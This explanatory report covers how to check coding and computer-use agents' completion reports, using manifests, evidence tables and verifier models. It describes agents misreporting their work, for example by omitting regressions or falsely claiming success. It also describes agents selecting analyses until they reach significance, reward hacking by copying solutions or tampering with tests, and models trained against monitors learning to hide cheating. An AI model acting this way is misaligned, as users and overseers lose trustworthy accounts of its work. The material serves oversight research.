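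The highest-scoring run may be one that broke the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that noncompliant runs were overrepresented among the highest scores. It therefore recommends auditing runs before ranking them. Similarly, an agent that keeps trying until something passes may end up selecting an attempt that took a shortcut.

#### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

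An agent analysing data can select evidence without rerunning anything, because it can choose among many reasonable analyses. If the data contain no real effect, a test planned in advance gives a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data of this kind and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

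Picking the best of about 15 independent tests would produce the lower figure, and the best of about 76 would produce the higher one. These counts are rough guides because different analyses of one dataset overlap. The prompt also invited the agents to look for something impressive, which an ordinary task might not do.

Gunsilius and colleagues point out that selection doesn't have to be deliberate. If the agent looks at the data before settling on an analysis, the usual guarantee no longer holds. On real data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout.

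Some agents adjusted their results for the number of tests they had run. This didn't solve the problem, because they had also decided which tests to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues instead reset the agent and rerun it on random parts of the data. They compute a multiplier:

λ = (how often the agent picks this analysis when its result looks favourable) ÷ (how often it picks it overall)

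By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. With λ = 2, a reported value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the method reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. The method requires many extra agent runs and an agent that behaves consistently.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also uses reruns, but to test whether a reported result is typical of the analyses that agents could have produced. Agents make it easy to search selectively, and also to repeat the search and see what other results were available.

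*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for exclusions made after seeing the results.

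#### Keeping every run

Such audits depend on someone keeping the unfavourable runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports 5,024 runs of small coding agents and publishes all of them. Three modified agents led their first trials, so a reader who saw only those trials would have counted three successes. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, none large enough to confirm an improvement.

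A full archive also makes it easier to match a number to the wrong run. In a sample of 256 numerical claims from papers by AI agents, *Beyond fabrication* found that about four in five unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. The table therefore has to name the run behind each number, even when every run is available.

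### Selection in the report

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that recorded its failures and then left them out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was improving an agent for PinchBench, a benchmark of varied agent tasks. It wrote a set of instructions for each kind of task and used keywords to choose among them. After the second round, it noted that the average score had risen from 72.8 to 76.5 but that four scores had fallen: a meeting summary from 97 to 0, a spreadsheet from 99 to 5, a contract from 100 to 62, and a system log from 36 to 22.

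Three later rounds scored lower, so the evaluation used the second version. In its final report, the agent mentioned none of the four regressions. It also claimed that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed one of them at 36 and 22, the same scores as for the system log.

On unseen cases, the delivered agent averaged 40.6 and the original 55.8. This drop may be partly chance, because the original agent's score on this benchmark varied widely when the researchers evaluated it again. Still, a user who depended on the agent for spreadsheets would have wanted to know about the fall from 99 to 5, regardless of the average.

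Wang and colleagues count a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. By that standard, the false statement about the zeros makes the report unsupported, but omitting the regressions would not have done so alone. A requirement-to-evidence table can also leave out regressions if its only relevant row is "the average score improves". The user needs a clause like R6, which protects what already worked, with a separate result for each task.

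#### What an honest report can leave out

Every report has to omit most of what happened, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

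The amount that a report omits is a weak indicator of whether the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. What they omit may matter more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). Their measure is coarse because most reports contain so few claims, but the result suggests that departures from the plan are among the things reports omit.

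A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would change a status in the table or a decision the reader has to make. The agent can leave out the files it opened while looking for the export code, but it has to mention that four slow runs came before a fast one. Smyth and colleagues found that in one OverclaimBench security audit, GPT-5.6-terra listed the areas it had covered but never mentioned 25 files it hadn't opened. Someone deciding whether to commission a second audit would need to know about those files.

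The agent has to apply this test itself and may judge wrongly. A fixed rule is easier to check. For example, a rule could require the report to list every failed run of a planned check on the delivered version beside the successful run.

### Why true records can't show that nothing is missing

If somebody removes one of 30 records, the other 29 are still true and their signatures still match. They look exactly like the full records of an experiment with 29 runs. Under Zhu and Chang's definition of sufficiency, the records alone aren't enough to determine whether the set is complete, because they fit both a full set of 29 and a set of 30 with one removed.

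Leaving out records can greatly change a result, even when every remaining record is accurate. In one simulated hotel market, a sale that falls through counts as zero gain. If six of 30 buyers reject the offer and an operator leaves them out, the average gain per buyer rises by 25%.

Completeness has to be measured against a list that exists before the results do. Zhu and Chang call theirs a manifest. It names every planned run, how often to repeat each one, what to do about retries, and how to calculate the result. The scheme then works in four steps:

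1. The operator signs the manifest, and an outside timestamping service records its digest.
2. Each planned run receives a signed ticket before it starts.
3. When a run ends, the system signs a receipt, whatever the outcome, and links it to the previous one.
4. A verifier matches the receipts with the planned runs and looks for any without a receipt.

The test used 15 buyer profiles, each under two sets of market rules, for a total of 30 assignments. The timestamps preceded the first ticket by five milliseconds. All 30 assignments produced receipts, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones, and the verifier passed the set as complete.

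Zhu and Chang then withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the verifier returned "inconclusive" for coverage because the manifest listed a 30th assignment. It also did not permit a summary of the results. It did confirm that the two sets of runs had followed the same protocol, which the remaining records were enough to establish.

A separate test withheld the buyers' private information instead. The verifier could confirm that all 30 runs were present, but it couldn't recalculate the economic results. Records can therefore include every run but lack the data needed to check the results, or contain that data but omit some runs. The system also caught a planted fault in which a retry hid an earlier attempt, and it accepted a legitimate retry that kept the earlier attempt in the record.

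The extra work took 0.021% of the model's running time and about 10 kilobytes per transaction, so overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

#### What the manifest misses

The verifier can confirm that records are complete only for runs that received a ticket. If the operator tries 100 versions privately and writes a manifest for the best one, the later records can be complete and still misleading. The operator can also choose buyers who favour the desired result, or enter false profiles that are consistent with each other. Zhu and Chang acknowledge these limits. In their trial, one operator held all the signing and decryption keys, so no independent party could have noticed a run that never received a ticket.

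The experiment used only one simulated market, one small model (Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B) and one run for each assignment. The researchers also designed the faults they tested, so catching all 11 doesn't show how the system would perform against someone determined to cheat.

Zhu and Chang add a caveat about their own specification, which they asked a language model to read and use to predict the verifier's decisions. The planned test failed because the model ran out of space before answering. In a later attempt, which departed from the plan, only 3 of 11 predictions matched. Zhu and Chang treat this result as exploratory, since the specification could be ambiguous or the model could be poor at reading it. Most of the errors arose because the specification didn't say whether a fault occurred before or after the manifest took effect. They proposed a correction but didn't adopt it, because their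 own rule was not to change the specification after seeing the result.

Zhu and Chang liken the manifest to preregistration, in which scientists publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. A reader can then notice if the paper reports a different outcome from the planned one. Both methods fail if the real search happened before registration, and both leave room for choice if the plan is vague. With a manifest, however, a program can do the comparison that a reader of a scientific paper has to do by hand.

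Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying a whole research analysis in advance would prevent selection by the agent but remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A strict plan removes less flexibility in a task like the invoice export, because it fixes the checks and leaves the design open. The agent can try 20 ways to build the export if it still has to run the same tests at the end.

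For R5, the plan could require three timed exports of 50,000 rows after the last edit, with all three times in the table. If only two times appear, R5 stays open. The harness can also show trial runs from earlier in the session, but detecting that somebody started five separate sessions and kept the best report requires a record outside those sessions that counts them.

### Evidence that the reader requests

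The reader can avoid part of the agent's selection by choosing the checks after the work is finished. Suppose an export feature fails for 20% of filters. The agent can demonstrate it with a filter that works, but a reader who tests five filters chosen at random has a 67% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.8⁵).

The harness should run each request once and return the result directly. Otherwise, the agent could repeat a request until it passes. Random requests also miss rare faults. If the export fails for only 1% of filters, five requests have about a 5% chance of finding a failure. A reader who understands the application can do better by asking for a difficult case, such as the largest customer's archived invoices, but the person who delegated the task may not know enough to do this.

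## Who should check the table, and how reliable are the checkers?

A script can check that every row has a working locator and a matching version, and a model that looks up the evidence can check most of the rest. In one test, such a model found 97% of planted faults, while models that only read the agent's account often did little better than guessing. But a false note from a supposed expert can make a model with full access abandon a correct verdict, so a person should still check the rows that matter most.

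### What each checker can see

| Checker | What it can see | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The fields somebody programmed it to compare | Almost nothing per row once it exists | Whether a test covers what the clause demands |
| Model that reads the report | The agent's own words | A few cents per clause | Whatever the agent omitted or got wrong |
| Model that inspects records and delivered state | Tool calls, files and databases | Roughly ten cents per clause, sometimes far more | Evidence it doesn't think to look for |
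| Person | All of this, and what the work is for | Minutes per row | Rows they have no time to open |

Suppose the agent in the invoice example marks R5, the 10-second limit for 50,000 rows, as met and cites tool call 62, which exported only 1,200 rows. A script confirms that the call exists and that the commit matches. A model that reads only the report finds nothing in it that contradicts the claim. A model that opens the call finds that the export had only 1,200 rows. A person may also know that the largest customer exports its invoices on the last day of the month, when the server is busiest.

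A script's reliability depends on its writer. As a baseline for VeriCUA, Sun, Yu and colleagues had a model write one checking script for each task. These scripts accepted 16.9% to 25.9% of the failed runs, depending on the environment. A script can look for data in the wrong place if its writer hasn't first inspected the application.

### Models that only read the account

Advani also tested whether language models could spot false successes by customer-service agents. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts from tau2-bench. For each run, they judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave their confidence.

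Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65.

The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same model scored 0.576. A checklist of five things to verify did not change that score, but adding the full task specification, which the agent never had, raised it to 0.632.

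The judges seem to have relied on confident language. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, the judges consistently found the admitted failures more suspicious (AUROC 0.18 to 0.30), although both groups had failed.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025 and could read the transcript but not query the database. Newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to ask a model whether a completion report sounds right.

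### Sauron: a checker that goes back to the source

Sauron, the verifier that Sanayei and colleagues developed at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, accepts a claim only after checking it against its source. It receives the user's request, the agent's final response, the execution record, the delivered state and a list of criteria. It then works in five steps:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence. It also writes a short summary of the task, which can guide the search but never counts as evidence.
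2. For each group, an investigator model searches the record and the delivered state, using queries that return only a small part of either.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with a locator for its source.
4. A separate evidence verifier retrieves the source. It compares exact values mechanically and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If it can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and tells the investigator why.
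5. The investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion, and a final check accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it.

Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the claims behind it. A receipt is much like a row of the requirement-to-evidence table, except that the checker, not the agent, collected the evidence.

In one example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies "Done—report updated". Sauron reads the saved report, which lists a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases. It then finds a total of $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved, and marks the criterion as unmet.

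In Sauron's comparison with the 2,586 human labels, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and people had labelled about 30% of the criteria as unmet. Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found 97% of those criteria. Of the criteria Sauron marked as unmet, 94% matched the human labels. Its F1 score was 0.96. The costs below are the published totals divided by the 100 tasks.

| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the final response | F1 | Cost per task |
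|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Delivered state and execution record | 0.52 | $2.35 |
| Gandalf | Delivered state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | State before and after the work | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Sauron | Delivered state and execution record | 0.96 | $2.98 |

Access to the evidence isn't enough to make a checker reliable. Agent-as-a-Judge, a system designed to check generated code, could inspect as much as Sauron but scored lower than the judge that saw only the response. A judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have scored about 0.46.

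A second test used faults that more closely resemble false table rows. Sanayei and colleagues planted a fault in a copy of a finished run, such as an invented claim or a write operation that silently failed, and paired it with a clean copy. Over 637 pairs, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean copies. Each check cost $0.21 and took 30 seconds. Autorubric flagged 51% of the faulty copies and 68% of the clean ones when it read only the response. When it also received the full execution record, it flagged 84% of the faulty copies and 13% of the clean ones.

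If the same rates applied to 1,000 rows marked as met, 50 of them falsely, Sauron would correctly flag about 49 rows and wrongly flag about 19. Autorubric without the record would catch about half of the false rows and wrongly flag roughly 650 others, too many for a reader to work through.

Sauron's accuracy depends more on access to the execution record than on verifying claims. When Sanayei and colleagues tested it on a smaller set of criteria, its F1 fell by 0.15 without the execution record, but by only 0.03 without claim verification. Turning off verification also cut the cost by 40%, so a user on a tight budget could probably do without it for minor clauses.

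Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. Sanayei and colleagues also ran Sauron on TRAIL, a collection of recorded agent errors with no delivered state to inspect. In records of general tasks, Sauron located 73% of the marked errors and got both the place and the type right for 44%. In records of programming tasks, those figures fell to 43% and 10%. Sauron beat the other judges but cost about $5.70 per record, roughly twice as much as they did. All of these results come from Sauron's developers, and the 97% figure covers one agent's work in one kind of task.

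### Other checkers that use the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their classification of false claims to compare a report with the earlier records. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the report.

On 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the model given the simple request found 60%. The claims FaithDetector flagged were also more often unfaithful (91% against 79%). In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code fetched each new page through a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the model given the simple request found nothing clearly wrong.

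The gap between 60% and 87% suggests that a checker needs to be told which errors to look for. But the classification and the test reports both come from SWE-chat, and the researchers who wrote the classification also labelled the claims, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. FaithDetector also reads only records, so it can at best mark a claim about the deployed service as unsupported if the agent never looked at that service.

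VeriCUA can inspect the machine itself after the agent stops. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared it with a model that judged each run from the supplied observations in a single call.

| Environment | Failed runs accepted by the single-call judge | Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
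| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports across the three environments. Part of its advantage comes from abstaining, because Sun, Yu and colleagues counted an abstention as a rejection. It abstained on 18–30% of runs, which a person would have to check. When it did decide, it was right in 89–95% of cases.

VeriCUA's advantage over other judges shrinks when the machine is no longer available to inspect. On recorded web tasks, it judged 82.7% of runs correctly, compared with 81.3% for the best competing judge. The delivered environment is therefore worth keeping available until somebody has checked the table.

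Sun, Chen and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on a different job, picking the best of several attempts. They used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts each, and rebuilt the final environments by replaying the commands. The choice affected the result in only 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing attempt first in 30 of these. A judge that used the same model but only scored the transcripts did so in 24. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74.

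That comparison is somewhat generous, because a task counted as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts passed, and a scheme with only a few possible verdicts can leave several attempts tied for the top rank. A user who had to pick one of them might still get a failed one. The certificates are still more informative than the scores. In an analysis of 180 attempts, 139 of the transcript judge's scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and a score of 0.52 doesn't show which requirement is in doubt.

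Sun, Chen and colleagues also report that the verifier identified reward-hacking solutions, which had passed the benchmark's own evaluator without properly solving the task. Such a verifier could therefore reject a row even though the cited test passed.

### A false note can overturn a correct verdict

Even a checker that finds the right evidence may not act on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could read the full execution record, run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first assessed a run three times without any hint, and the majority decided its verdict. The researchers then told the judge in a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion, and repeated the three assessments.

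The test used four models as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, on five datasets. Every judge reversed some correct verdicts on every dataset when given a false note. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the judge reversed 40% of its previously correct verdicts.

In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the note, but it passed the run only without the note.

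Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. The judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. It accounted for 67–75% of the verdicts that the two Claude judges wrongly changed. The smaller models more often invented evidence or stopped searching too early. The Claude judges also changed more verdicts when they had investigated for longer. This correlation is weak, and difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, but longer investigation evidently didn't stop the judges from changing their verdicts.

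The wording of the note strongly affected the judge's verdict. Saying that there was an error had much more effect than asking the judge to check for one. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a note from an expert had more effect than one from an earlier language-model judge. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the task overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without any remedy, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts but corrected 30% of wrong ones.

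| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Instructions distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires cited evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that reviews each "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The checklist is the most relevant remedy because it resembles a requirement-to-evidence table. The judge had to derive the criteria itself, cite an observation for each, and pass the run only if every criterion had support. It still overturned almost as many correct verdicts as before, so making the checker fill in its own table is evidently a poor defence against a misleading hint.

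#### What this implies for rows marked "met"

An agent's table gives the checker a verdict on every clause before they have looked at anything. If false notes sway checkers, a column of "met" might too. This is an inference, because Brown and colleagues tested notes from supposed reviewers, not tables written by agents.

Some of their results support it. Judges were swayed most by flat assertions without "might" or "probably", and "Met" is such an assertion. On SWE-bench, the dataset closest to ordinary coding work, false notes of success overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of failure did. Advani's best judge also did slightly better without the agent's closing message.

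Other results suggest a smaller effect. On the other four datasets, notes of success had less effect than notes of failure. A note in the middle of the record had about half the effect of one in the instructions. The checker may also give the table less weight than an expert's opinion because the table is the agent's account of its own work.

This precaution takes little enough effort to be worth adopting without waiting for proof. The harness can give the checker only the clauses and the locators, leaving out the status column and the agent's summary. After the checker reaches its own verdicts, a script can compare them with the agent's and list the rows where they differ. The checker should also be free to look beyond the locators, since the agent chose them.

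### What people do with the evidence

A person can notice problems that no field in the table covers. In one of the SWE-chat sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added four items to a list of open tasks and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. The user asked how that could be, and a recount gave 10. The user noticed the problem without a locator, by remembering the earlier number and paying attention.

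Yang and colleagues summarise earlier research in which programmers checked generated code by reading it, running it, using analysis tools and looking up documentation. In another study they cite, developers asked agents to run the code, show the changes and explain where the edits were. Developers who ask for these things would probably use a good locator.

Some evidence also suggests that people can rely on explanations instead of checking. Yang and colleagues mention a participant in a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues who relied on a comment in the generated code, although the code didn't do what the comment described. Brown and colleagues cite research in public administration and pathology on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's advice. An evidence column full of commit hashes could similarly reassure readers, especially those who never open the commits.

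None of these studies compared readers of the same report with and without an evidence column, so they can't show whether the column prompts more checking or more false confidence. That probably depends on how easy the evidence is to open. A reader may well look if clicking "tool call 62" shows the command and its output, but the locator may go mostly unused if the reader has to search a 3,000-line log.

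*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that tries to reduce the work of checking. It runs beside a coding agent and copies the session's records. A model then groups the records into steps and artifacts and connects these in a graph, with links labelled "produces", "checked by" or "supports", for example. The reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the file, test or command behind it.

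In one trial, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis. Its final status reported one passing test run. The graph showed that one run had checked the function's main behaviour, that the agent had then handled the case where a requested node is missing, and that a later test had covered that case. The reviewer could therefore see how much of the function each check covered.

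Kim and colleagues present two such cases but no measurements of whether reviewers became faster or more accurate. The copied records are reliable, but the model can link them incorrectly, so a "supports" link is another claim to check. Readers may trust the link too much because it looks like part of the record. For this reason, the tool lets them reach the original records in one step.

### When agents train against the checker

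A checker that works well may stop working if its verdicts become the reward in training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves.

The Qwen Team assesses checkers by whether they can be used at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand attempts to exploit them. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and capture more of it, but they are easier to exploit. Human experts judge what the user wants well and are hard to exploit, but they can't review enough work.

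The team found that in 4.3% of a Qwen model's training runs, the agent retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. These runs passed the tests 72% of the time, against 60% for all runs, so ordinary training on test results would reinforce the habit. Runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average, so the same training would discourage tampering.

The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored how the agent reached each solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This suggests that a checker with access to the execution record is much harder to exploit than a test suite alone. The team doesn't expect the improvement to last without further updates, because a stronger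 model may find shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect.

Sanayei and colleagues suggest using Sauron to provide training rewards but haven't tried it. Its 97% detection rate was measured on faults that nobody had optimised to escape it. They also cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide the signs of cheating. If a developer trains an agent on one checker's verdicts, it makes sense to keep a second checker out of training and compare both with human judgments from time to time. A growing gap between the two checkers would show that the agent is learning the first one's weaknesses.

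An agent can exploit a checker's errors without any training if it can resubmit a row until the checker accepts it. Suppose the checker misses 3% of false rows, independently each time. Over ten different false versions of a row, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The harness should count rejected submissions and show the number beside the row.

### Checking only some rows

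Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the row. Let q be the chance that the row is false, d the chance that the check finds this out, L the loss if the user relies on the false row, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

q · d · L > c

Suppose a false "met" would cost $50 to fix later. A model check costs about 12 cents per criterion, Sauron's average, plus 10 cents to cover the occasional false alarm that a person has to clear up, so it is worthwhile if the row has more than about a 0.5% chance of being false. A five-minute check by a person costs $5, so it is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 10%. If the row concerns access to customers' invoices and an error would cost $5,000, the human check is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.1%.

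These losses are invented, but they support a simple division of work. The script and the model check every row, and the person checks the rows where an error would cause a large loss and those where the model disagrees with the agent. Some checks, such as 300 timed exports or an expert's review of the code, take too much time or money to run every time, so the reader has to choose when to run them.

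A fast filter can help choose which runs to check. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in agents' closing messages. The 10% of runs it rated most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs were false alarms. It takes about a millisecond per run. The classifier needs examples from the same kind of work, because its AUROC fell from 0.83 to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Agents could also learn to avoid the words it relies on.

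Advani reports that the best language-model judge found only 13% of false successes at the same 10% flagging rate, but this figure isn't comparable with the classifier's. The published numbers imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would therefore have found only about 22% of the false successes in its set. The classifier still had the better AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

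Random sampling covers the false rows that no filter suspects, but it is weak protection for a single report. If three of 40 rows are false and the reader checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.59

To raise this to 95%, the reader would have to check 25 of the 40. Sampling is more useful across many reports. A company that checks five random rows from each of 60 reports has 300 results, enough to estimate what share of its agent's rows are false and to notice if a new model raises that share. As with any check the reader requests, the harness should draw the rows only after the agent has finished.

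If the sample contains a false row, the reader should check the whole table, because most of the unfaithful reports Yang and colleagues found contained more than one unfaithful claim.
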